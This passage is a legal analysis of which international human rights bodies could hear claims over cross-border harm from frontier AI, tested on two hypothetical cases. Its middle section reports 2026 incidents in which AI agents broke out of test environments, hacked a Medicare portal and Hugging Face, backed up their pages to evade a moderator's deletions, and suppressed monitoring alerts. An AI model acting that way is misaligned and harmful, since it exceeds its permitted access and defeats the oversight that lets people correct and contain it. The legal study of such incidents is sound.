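| State | ICCPR | Complaints by individuals | Complaints by other states (Article 41) | Regional human rights court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ratified 1992 | No | Yes | None |
| China | Signed 1998, not ratified | No | No | None |
| United Kingdom | Ratified 1976 | No | Yes | European Court |
| France | Joined 1980 | Yes, since 1984 | No | European Court |
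| Canada | Joined 1976 | Yes, since 1976 | Yes | None |
| Japan | Ratified 1979 | No | No | None |
| South Korea | Joined 1990 | Yes, since 1990 | Yes | None |
| Australia | Ratified 1980 | Yes, since 1991 | Yes | None |

The ratifications and Article 41 declarations come from an edition of the United Nations treaty record published when the ICCPR had 173 parties. For individual complaints, the official record is the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, as of May 2026. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026) lists 175 parties in March 2026. The two new parties were South Sudan and Oman, so China's entry is still correct. France or Japan could have made an Article 41 declaration since the older edition, though there is no sign that either did.

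The United States is bound by the ICCPR but has not joined its Optional Protocol, which forbids the Committee to receive individuals' complaints about states that haven't joined. The Committee would therefore have to reject the family's complaint without considering the outbreak. Of the ICCPR's 175 parties, 59 have not joined the Protocol.

China has signed the ICCPR but not ratified it, so it hasn't taken on the treaty's duties. As a signatory, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but it would be hard to turn that into a duty to inspect AI developers. The ICCPR does apply in Hong Kong, where Britain introduced it before the handover, but China's main developers are on the mainland. China has ratified the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights, so that treaty's committee can ask about AI and health when it reviews China, but individuals can't complain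 to the committee about China.

### Complaints by individuals to the Committee

Of the states in the table, only Canada, France, South Korea and Australia can be taken to the Human Rights Committee by an individual. The family would first have to try the courts of the source state. The Committee would then send the complaint to the government, consider both sides' written arguments and adopt its views. These are non-binding, but they can call for compensation, an investigation or a change in the law.

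An AI claim would probably fail before it reached the merits, when the Committee decides whether it can hear the complaint at all. The Palestinian villagers lost at that stage in Yassin v. Canada. Complainants who get past it nearly always win. According to figures from UN Geneva, the Committee found violations in 71 of the 72 complaints it decided on the merits over the two sessions up to March 2026.

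France's reservation to the Protocol bars the Committee from considering a matter that another international body is examining or has already considered, so a family that lost in Strasbourg probably could not try again in Geneva. Since the Committee takes the wider view of jurisdiction, the family should apply to it first. Children could also bring a claim against France before the Committee on the Rights of the Child, which decided *Sacchi*.

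None of these four countries has much of the frontier AI industry, but France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere. A decision about either company would help claimants elsewhere because it would be the first ruling on whether the impact test covers AI.

### A complaint by another government

For the United States, Article 41 of the ICCPR offers a partial substitute. It lets one state complain that another is not fulfilling its obligations, as long as both have declared that they accept the procedure. The Human Rights Committee (2023) counted fifty such states in March 2023. The United States is one of them, so the other 49 could complain about it, including Peru but not Kenya.

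Kenya could change that quickly by making a declaration. The United Kingdom and Canada accept complaints only from states that made their own declarations at least twelve months earlier, but the American declaration has no such waiting period. A declaration would also expose Kenya to complaints from the other fifty states that have made one.

If Peru used Article 41, it would first write to the United States, which would have three months to answer. If the two governments had not settled the matter within six months of the United States receiving that letter, either could refer it to the Committee. The Committee would check that the victims had tried the American courts or that proceedings there were unreasonably slow. It would then meet in private and help the two governments look for a settlement. The Committee would have to report within twelve months of the referral.

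If the two governments do not settle, Article 41 confines the Committee's report to a brief statement of the facts, with both governments' arguments attached, so the Committee cannot declare that the United States violated the right to life. With both governments' consent, it can appoint a five-member conciliation commission, which makes findings of fact and suggests how the governments might settle. Völkerrechtsblog's *Towards an amicable solution in the universal human rights system* contrasts this consent requirement with the UN convention against racial discrimination, under which conciliation is compulsory.

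No state seems ever to have used Article 41. ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders, counts only three registered state complaints in the fifty-year history of the UN's expert committees. All three went to the committee on racial discrimination in 2018. Qatar filed two, against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Palestine filed one against Israel. Governments have reason to hold back, because a complaint is in practice an unfriendly gesture, even though the Committee says it reflects legitimate community interests. Peru, for example, may value trade with the United States more than a statement of facts from the Committee.

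Interest in inter-state communications has grown since 2018. BIICL's *Inter-state communications before UN treaty bodies*, by Rosana Garciandia and Jean Pierre Gauci, introduces a collection of articles on the procedure, including one of their own on whether several states could complain together. A joint complaint would suit AI risk, because a dozen affected states would be harder to punish than one, and all would face the same danger.

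### Reviews in Geneva

Every party to the ICCPR must also report periodically to the Human Rights Committee, which questions the government in public and publishes its concerns and recommendations. Organisations can submit their own evidence without being victims or having gone to court first. The Committee raised American drone strikes and surveillance in such reviews. This is the easiest way to get an official opinion on AI and people abroad, though the opinion would be only one paragraph among many recommendations.

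The Committee last reviewed the United States in October 2023 and normally leaves years between reviews. It finished reviewing Canada in March 2026 and has recently adopted the questions for Australia's next report, so neither country's review is an immediate opportunity to raise AI. UN Geneva also reports that the Committee could not hold its autumn 2025 session because of the UN's financial crisis, and that its rapporteur warned it would be unable to do its job fully if the shortage of money continued.

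In the Human Rights Council's separate universal periodic review, governments question each of the 193 UN members, whether or not it has ratified any treaty. The Council is made up of states. The United States left it in 2025 and missed its review that November. CBS News' *U.S. set to become first nation to refuse a U.N. Human Rights* (2026) reports that the country again refused to take part in the review, rescheduled for 10 November 2026, with the State Department saying "we give no credibility to the agency". The review cannot proceed without the country's participation, so the Council postponed it, citing "continued non-cooperation", according to WOKV's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026). Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed* (2026) gives the new dates as 18–29 January 2027.

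Despite this boycott, the United States is still a party to the ICCPR and still has to report to the Human Rights Committee. The treaty has no withdrawal clause, and the Committee considers that states can't leave. But the boycott fits a wider retreat. Amnesty International's *USA* describes how the administration announced in January 2026 that the United States was withdrawing from 66 international organisations, conventions and treaties, including the UN climate convention. Given that retreat, the government may well report to the Committee late or not at all.

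### The Inter-American Commission

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, in Washington, is probably the best international option for an individual with a complaint against the United States. It hears complaints against every member of the Organization of American States. For members that have not ratified the American Convention, including the United States and Canada, it applies the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man (1948), whose first article protects life. The Inter-American Court said in 1989 that the Declaration is a source of legal obligations for these states, but the United States has always maintained that it is not binding.

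Any person, or any organisation legally recognised by a member state of the Organization of American States, can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. They must normally try the domestic courts first and file within six months of the final decision. The Commission can find a violation and recommend compensation or new laws. It can't send a case against the United States to the Inter-American Court, because the United States has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

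The American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man has no jurisdiction clause, and the Inter-American Commission has applied it to acts outside a state's territory. In 1996 Cuban military aircraft shot down two small civilian planes in international airspace, killing four people. In 1999 the Commission held Cuba responsible, although Cuba had never had the victims in custody. This approach is wider than the European Court's in Banković, but Cuba itself had fired the missiles that killed the victims.

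In the petition most like an AI claim, filed in December 2005, Inuit from Alaska and Canada complained that American greenhouse gas emissions were destroying their way of life. The Commission declined to process it the following year because the information did not allow it to determine whether the alleged facts would amount to a violation, though it invited the petitioners to a hearing in 2007. An AI petitioner today could rely on OC-23/17, which was issued after the Inuit petition, but would need better evidence of what American officials knew and how their inaction endangered particular people.

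In December 2025 the family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian, petitioned the Commission over his death in an American missile strike on a boat in the Caribbean. The US government's response will be a good guide to how it would respond to a petition about AI. But because the case concerns a missile strike, it can't settle whether the United States must regulate companies to protect foreigners.

### The European Court

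For developers in Britain or France, the European Court offers the best remedies. It can award money and, as in the Land of Fires case, require wider reforms. Anyone in the world can apply within four months of the final decision in the national courts. But jurisdiction is harder to establish there than in the other forums, and on the Court's present case law the outbreak family would almost certainly fail to establish it.

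Someone who lives in London would be a better applicant than someone abroad. Her presence there puts her within British jurisdiction, so she could complain that Britain had failed to protect her life from an AI model developed in the city. She would still have to show that she was a victim, which is difficult before an accident has happened. If she won, Britain would have to regulate the developer. That would also benefit people in Lima and Nairobi who were not parties to the case, so advocates who want to protect people abroad may do best to represent someone in Britain.

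### The International Court of Justice

A government that relied on the no-harm rule would want to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. The Court can decide a case only if both states have consented, either in general or for that kind of dispute. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has not given any. The ICCPR has no clause that sends disputes to the Court. Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia have given general consent, with exceptions, so a claim against one of them is at least possible.

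An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent. The UN General Assembly can vote to ask the Court any legal question, and the United States and China each have one vote and no veto. Because there is no claimant, nobody has to try domestic remedies first. The answer would not be binding, but lawyers and national judges would cite it for decades.

Getting the question through the Assembly takes a campaign. Law students in the Pacific started the climate change campaign in 2019, Vanuatu took it up, and the Assembly adopted the request by consensus in March 2023. The Court answered in July 2025. The Assembly can also make a request without consensus, as it did in 1994, when it voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask about nuclear weapons. Most of the states that had nuclear weapons objected.

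UN agencies can also ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions, but only about matters within their own work. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, because the legality of weapons was outside the organisation's work. The Court might refuse a WHO question about AI and engineered pandemics for the same reason, unless the question kept closely to public health.

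Even if the vote to request an opinion on AI succeeds, the answer might not help claimants. The judges might leave open what states owe people abroad, as they did in the climate opinion, or they might adopt the Strasbourg court's position, which would be worse for claimants than no opinion. It might be safer to ask what due diligence requires of states that host frontier developers, and leave jurisdiction out.

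The Inter-American Court also gives advisory opinions at the request of any member of the Organization of American States. If Colombia, Chile or Peru asked whether the source-control test covers frontier AI, the judges could not easily avoid the question, because the test is the court's own.

### The source state's own courts

Nearly all the complaint procedures require claimants to try the domestic courts first, so that a state has a chance to put things right before an international body criticises it. Claimants need not pursue a remedy that is unavailable or plainly useless, but *Sacchi* showed that merely doubting a remedy will work does not excuse them from trying it.

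In the United States, a claim against the federal government would face several legal barriers. When the Senate approved the ICCPR, it declared that the treaty's main provisions were not self-executing, so people can't rely on them in court without further legislation. The Supreme Court held in DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989) that the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from private violence. In 2020 it said that foreigners outside American territory have no constitutional rights.

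The law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes injuries in foreign countries. In Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain (2004), a Mexican doctor argued that this exclusion did not apply to him because American officials had planned his kidnapping inside the United States. The Court disagreed, holding that the exclusion depends on where the injury is suffered. The ruling closely fits the AI claim, which is entirely about bad decisions at home that hurt people abroad.

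The clearer it is that American courts would reject the claim, the easier it is for the family to persuade the Inter-American Commission that there was no remedy to try. A careful lawyer might still file a short case in those courts, expecting to lose, to prevent a later dispute about whether a remedy existed.

Suing the developer is more promising than suing the government. A foreigner can bring an ordinary negligence claim in a Californian court without having to establish human rights jurisdiction. The judge may send the case to the victims' own country if that seems more convenient, and proving causation would be expensive. But a court could order the company to pay damages and hand over its records, which no international committee can do. British judges have become fairly open to such cases. In Vedanta v. Lungowe (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue in England over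 pollution from a copper mine owned by an English company's subsidiary.

The Ramstein litigation shows that a national court may also find broader duties in its own constitution than any treaty imposes, though the family in that case lost.

### Emergency orders

Most of these procedures take years, while a developer may release a model weeks after testing it. The Human Rights Committee, the Inter-American Commission and the European Court can all act faster by asking a state to take interim measures to prevent irreparable harm while they consider the case. The European Court treats its requests as binding. The Human Rights Committee says that a state that ignores one breaches its duty of good faith under the Optional Protocol. The Inter-American Commission claims similar authority, but the United States regards the Commission's requests as recommendations.

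The International Court of Justice can order interim measures in a dispute between states, but not when it gives an advisory opinion. Even binding orders can come too late. In March 1999 the Court ordered the United States not to execute Walter LaGrand, a German national, while Germany's case was pending, but Arizona executed him the same day.

These measures suit imminent AI dangers better than remote ones. If an agent is already inside a hospital's network and the developer won't cooperate, the patients could ask for an order that the source state have the agent shut down and the logs preserved. People who want to stop the release of a model because it might one day help a terrorist would probably fail, as the opponents of French nuclear tests did, because the harm is too remote.

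### A customary right to life

Customary international law could in principle fill the gaps in the table, because it binds China as well as the United States. A rule becomes customary when states generally follow it and regard it as law. The ban on arbitrary killing easily qualifies, since even governments that kill people unlawfully deny doing so or offer a justification. The American military's 2018 handbook, which Just Security quotes, lists murder among the violations of norms so fundamental that states can't depart from them even by treaty.

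The duty to protect people from private companies is less secure. Nearly every state regulates dangerous industries, which is some evidence of a general practice. But a government may inspect chemical plants because its voters want it to or its constitution requires it, without ever considering international law. General Comment 36 can't show that states regulate because they believe international law requires it, since it interprets a treaty and was written by experts, not states.

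Customary international law also leaves unsettled whether a state must protect the lives of people abroad. Claimants can argue that a customary rule may protect everyone everywhere, because it has no jurisdiction clause as treaties do. This argument works quite well for killings by a state's own forces, and the handbook accepts it there. It doesn't work for harm by private companies, because a customary rule extends only as far as states have accepted it, and states openly disagree about whether they must regulate companies to protect foreigners' lives. Customary law would therefore help the victims of an AI weapon fired by a government, but would do little for the victims of an AI agent that escaped a company's control.

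The Human Rights Committee can hear complaints only about rights in the ICCPR, so a claim based on customary international law needs another forum. National courts sometimes provide one. In Nevsun Resources v. Araya (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to four that Eritrean workers could proceed with a claim that a Canadian mining company had breached customary bans on slavery and forced labour. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the claim was valid.

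### What anyone has tried so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have filed a petition with a human rights body over the danger of frontier AI to people abroad, and no state or UN organ seems to have requested an advisory opinion on it. The clearest proposal is still the 2023 suggestion that another state use Article 41 against the United States. It came from the advocates who treated the White House's mention of existential risk as an admission.

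They acknowledged that a government would need the courage to bring the complaint, that the Committee could not impose sanctions, and that the US government might ignore the result. They still hoped that international embarrassment would lead to domestic action and that the case would make more people aware of the risk. They also saw that the case might backfire by letting opponents present AI safety rules as something foreigners wanted to impose on Americans.

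Since the boycott of November 2026, a complaint looks less likely to embarrass Washington and more likely to provoke a backlash. It might still influence members of Congress who were already considering AI bills, or the many states that buy American models. A request for an advisory opinion might reach those audiences more easily, since it accuses nobody and Washington can't block it by staying away.

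## Two AI claims tested step by step

Nobody has brought a claim about the danger of frontier AI to a human rights body, but the incidents of 2026 give a fairly good idea of the facts one might involve. Two hypothetical claims are based closely on those facts. In Claim A, an escaped agent has killed people in another country. In Claim B, a government wants to stop a danger abroad before it hurts anyone.

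### The incidents of 2026

In the most relevant incident, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

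OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI's delay in telling those affected caused more anger than the breach. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed them much sooner. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

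The July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was much larger. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and compromised the platform's production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it on 16 November. According to the complaint, as described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), about 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but that OpenAI assumed the activity was part of the evaluation and carried on. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified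 (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

In the German incident, which began in May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board. When the site's moderator started deleting their pages in June, the agents created backups, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026). Outside researchers found the edits in late August, and Reuters published the story on 4 September. OpenAI had known for weeks by then (NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company explained that it had considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared.

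Anthropic also admitted that its models had compromised three organisations during testing, and on 9 September it reported a fourth incident, as EJIL: Talk! notes. A Ukrainian news site reports that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May (bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*). OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). By mid-October its public list had 19 incidents, including one in which a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from an unnamed government website (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Bonta gives a higher figure of more than 80 losses of control, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety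 Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports of what happened in testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

None of these reports mentions a death, and viewing health statistics without authorisation does not threaten anyone's life, so the incidents do not by themselves support a right-to-life claim. Several US states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT conversations that they say encouraged people to harm themselves or others, but those cases do not concern escaped agents. The incidents matter mainly as evidence of what governments now know.

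### Claim A: deaths in an Australian hospital

Suppose in February 2027 a private developer in the United States is testing a new agent on its own servers. The agent reaches the internet, gets into the network of a hospital in Melbourne and disables a system that the intensive care ward depends on. Four patients die before staff can restore it. Nobody told the agent to access a hospital's network, and the American government had no part in the test. The patients' families accuse the United States of failing to protect the right to life. No court or committee has decided a case like this or Claim B, so the answers to both are the author's analysis.

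Under the Human Rights Committee's impact test, the families' best argument is that the impact was direct, since nobody decided to attack the hospital. The United States would answer that paragraph 63 of General Comment 36 does not cover a company's activities, and the families would rely on paragraph 22. The Committee would probably find jurisdiction, but with its members divided, as they were in the shipwreck case.

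The Inter-American Court's source-control test favours the families even more. After the Hugging Face breach, Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) pointed out that the agents had reached other companies' networks while their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, somebody could have unplugged those computers. The same would be true of the agent in Melbourne, so the source state could have had the activity stopped at any time. The best defence is that the Court has applied its test only to environmental harm. That might succeed, but four deaths that investigators can trace to one building are an easier case for extending the test than climate change was. An Inter-American judge seems slightly more likely than not to extend it.

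The families would lose under the European approach. They would rely on the Strasbourg court's remark that its climate ruling did not cover more localised cross-border harm, since harm involving one developer and one hospital is very localised. But the court requires control over the person, and its exceptions concern violence by a state's agents. The United States' reading of the ICCPR also excludes the families, because the patients were never in American territory.

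Foreseeability is the strongest step in the families' argument. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that proving somebody could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the frontier-model evaluator METR, lists 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

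This evidence shows what experts and developers knew, but the claim depends on what the government knew or should have known. Statements by American officials help the families on this point. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI after the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The ICCPR applies to every part of a federal state, so the United States could hardly maintain that nobody in its government foresaw such an attack. The complaint is still weaker evidence than an admission, because Bonta is trying to win a case and claims only that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack on a software platform.

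The United States would say that the agents of 2026 mostly took information and that none of them disabled a hospital. That is its best point on foreseeability, but taking information is not very far from disabling a system. California also alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, and an agent that can change a system can also break it. A court would probably find that this kind of accident was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which hospital it would affect.

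The question of care is harder to decide. In September Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover the incidents then coming to light. An obvious precaution is to keep models off the live internet during tests, and OpenAI says it now does this. If one developer can do this, the government would have trouble arguing that requiring it of all developers was too burdensome.

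But the government obtained the White House accord and told developers to disclose incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since given four outside evaluators access to its internal models, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. The California lawsuit, which helps the families on foreseeability, helps the defence on this step because it shows an American authority enforcing the law against a careless developer. The families would probably win this step if no rule required the developer to isolate its tests, but would probably lose it if there was such a rule and the government had checked that the developer followed it.

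The developer's conduct is not the state's own, because the government neither instructed the developer nor controlled the test. The families must therefore rely on the failure to regulate and show that better rules had a real prospect of preventing the deaths. This should not be difficult, because an agent with no internet connection can't reach Melbourne. The United States might blame the hospital, and Kwon made a related point when he suggested to the Australian inquiry that organisations invest more in protecting their websites. His advice is sensible, but Australia's failures would not excuse the United States, just as Malta's role did not excuse Italy.

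The families then have no effective forum for their claim against the United States. The Inter-American Commission could take their petition but could not compel the United States to act, and the Human Rights Committee can't hear a complaint from them against the United States. The Committee could hear one against Australia if the hospital had ignored the lessons of June. That would be an odd result, because it would examine Australia's failure to keep the agent out but not the United States' failure to contain it.

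Australia has more options than the families. Both governments have accepted the Article 41 procedure, so Australia could bring the first complaint under it. Australia would also have a strong claim under the no-harm rule, since four deaths are plainly significant harm. However, the International Court of Justice could not hear that claim unless the United States consented.

The families' most practical option would be to sue the developer in California, where the law is also unsettled. AFP quotes Gabriel Weil, another law professor, as saying that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law currently treats an agent very differently. His colleague Matthew Tokson describes a disagreement over whether developers should pay whenever an agent breaks out and causes damage, or only when they were negligent. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into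 companies on their own* notes that no settled rule makes the lab answerable. Australia may eventually offer another route, as it is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm (Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026)).

In Claim A, the United States probably breached the right to life under the wider views of jurisdiction, but no body with the power to bind it is ever likely to find a breach.

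### Claim B: an unreleased model

For Claim B, suppose that an American developer announces that it can't rule out catastrophic capabilities in a model that is still in training and hasn't hurt anyone. Canada or Japan asks the United States to halt the training until independent experts have examined the model, and the United States refuses. OpenAI was in a position similar to the developer's in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", a threshold for dangerous cybersecurity capabilities in its own safety framework. It unveiled Astra within weeks.

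The claimant is now a government, which has no right to life of its own. It can complain that the United States is breaching its duties to the people of Canada or Japan, or it can rely on the no-harm rule, a duty the United States owes to the government directly.

The first problem for the human rights version is jurisdiction. The model is unreleased, so it can harm people in Toronto or Osaka only if it escapes, thieves copy it or somebody inside the company misuses it. The objecting government would argue that the impact test must cover threats, because a duty to prevent deaths is useless once they have happened. That is right about the purpose of the duty, but the Human Rights Committee would still have to find a *direct* impact, and it would probably decline to find one in a chain of events that has not begun.

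The source-control test is more promising, because the source state's control is greatest before release. But OC-23/17 is inconsistent about whether damage must occur first, so it is unclear whether the claim would pass. The European approach excludes the claim for the same reason as before. The United States has no more control over Canada's residents than over those of any other foreign country, and this claim doesn't involve a particular hospital that would make the harm local.

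On risk, a developer may say it "cannot rule out" a danger when its tests have failed to settle the question, so the words don't mean that the model is dangerous or even that it probably is. The United States would compare the claim with the Tahitians' complaint about French nuclear tests. That complaint failed because scientists disagreed about the danger. Canada's best reply is that this doubt comes from the company that knows the model best and has the most to lose by expressing it. An escape during training is also no longer far-fetched. According to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in the autumn that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

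This evidence is probably enough to create a duty to investigate, but not enough to show a real and immediate risk to anyone's life. It supports a stronger claim under the no-harm rule, because the International Law Commission counts a low probability of disaster as a risk. Canada would do better to base its case on an AI agent attacking power stations on its own than on a terrorist misusing the model.

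Whether the United States has taken too little care depends on what Canada asks for. Halting the training would be expensive, and the United States would argue that experts are already examining such models. One of the assessments OpenAI has agreed to covers its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Canada could answer that the company chose these evaluators and that no government has checked their work. It could also cite the Inter-American Court's environmental rule that a project must wait during consultations, though that rule would give Canada no veto. A tribunal would probably not require the United States to stop the training, but might well require it to share the test results and consult Canada about emergency plans.

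Causation is in one way easier to show than in Claim A, because there are no deaths to explain. The difficulty is that halting one model might delay the risk by only a few months, since OpenAI says that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities. This objection doesn't defeat a request for information, because Canada could use a warning about one model to prepare for the next.

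Canada has more forums available to it than Japan. It has accepted the Article 41 procedure and could complain about the United States now, whereas Japan would first have to make a declaration. As a member of the Organization of American States, Canada could also ask the Inter-American Court for an advisory opinion on whether the source-control test covers frontier AI, which Japan cannot do. Either country could campaign in the UN General Assembly for an opinion from the International Court of Justice. But Canada might hesitate because it hosts Cohere and would be arguing for duties that it would then owe to others.

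Claim B would therefore probably fail as a demand to stop the training. It has a respectable basis, mostly in the no-harm rule, as a demand for information and consultation, but no court that can bind the United States could hear it.

### The two claims compared

| Step | Claim A: deaths in a hospital | Claim B: an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction under the impact test | Probably yes | Probably no |
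| Jurisdiction under the source-control test | Slightly more likely than not | Open |
| Jurisdiction on the European approach | No | No |
| Sufficient risk | Probably yes, after the incidents of 2026 | Enough for a duty to investigate, probably not for a halt |
| Failure of care | Probably yes, unless the government required isolated tests and checked them | Probably no for refusing a halt, perhaps yes for withholding information |
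| Company conduct and causation | Private conduct, but better rules had a real prospect of saving the patients | No deaths to explain, though substitution weakens the case for a halt |
| No-harm rule between states | Strong | Arguable, and better than the human rights claim |
| Forum | Inter-American Commission for the families, Article 41 for Australia, a private lawsuit against the developer | Article 41 for Canada but not yet for Japan, or an advisory opinion |

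Claim A's outcome depends heavily on which body's view of jurisdiction applies. The view applied matters less for Claim B, because even a court that accepted jurisdiction would probably not order a halt.

### Which facts would change the answers

An earlier incident affects foreseeability more than anything else. Claim A is set after a year of disclosures. If the patients had died at the beginning of 2026, the families would have had little evidence that the government should have foreseen the deaths. METR was already collecting cases for a risk report covering February and March, so specialists had some warning, but a court would hesitate to assume that a ministry had read them. If an agent had already interrupted a hospital's systems and the staff had caught it in time, foreseeability would be almost indisputable. In Claim B, the decisive incident would be an earlier escape by the same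 model. The developer's doubt would then concern a danger that had already appeared, and the case for suspending training would be much stronger.

If an American intelligence agency had commissioned the test in Claim A and directed how the developer ran it, the test would be the state's own activity. Paragraph 63 would then apply without relying on paragraph 22, and the United States would have a duty to respect life as well as to protect it. It could still argue that the agency never asked for an attack on a hospital. A government contract would not be enough for Claim B to succeed, because that claim's main weakness is the evidence of danger.

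A warning from the affected state would add to what the government knew, provided the government received it. After the Medicare breach, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that Australia had voiced its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). That informed the company, but the duty belongs to the United States. Suppose Australia had also written to the State Department in January 2027 to say that this developer's agents were probing Australian hospitals. The United States would then have known of a danger to particular people, much as Italy did after the first phone call from the boat. If the United States did nothing for a month, the families would almost certainly establish a failure of care. In Claim B, Canada has already objected, so another general warning would add little,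 but evidence that a criminal group was trying to steal the model would add a lot.

A refused request for information would help Claim B most, because Canada could then complain that the United States would not even disclose the risk. Otherwise, Canada is asking a tribunal to overrule the American government on how much risk to accept. The need to keep methods of attack secret could justify withholding some details, but hardly everything. Cost is a poor excuse too, because OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome laws requiring them to report breaches by their agents (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). In Claim A, a refusal to hand over the agent's logs would also count against the United States.

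Affected states can't count on getting the information from the company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his investigative subpoena with a 14-page letter about events it had already disclosed and didn't provide the documents he had asked for. If that is true, a foreign ministry with no subpoena would probably get even less. Australia's government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to deal with this problem. A new regulator would be able to penalise companies that fail to notify the government rapidly of incidents or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

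None of these changes would give the Melbourne families a hearing before the Human Rights Committee against the United States. But if the same American company had run the same test in a data centre in Canada or South Korea, the families could complain to the Committee about the host state, because both countries have joined the Optional Protocol.
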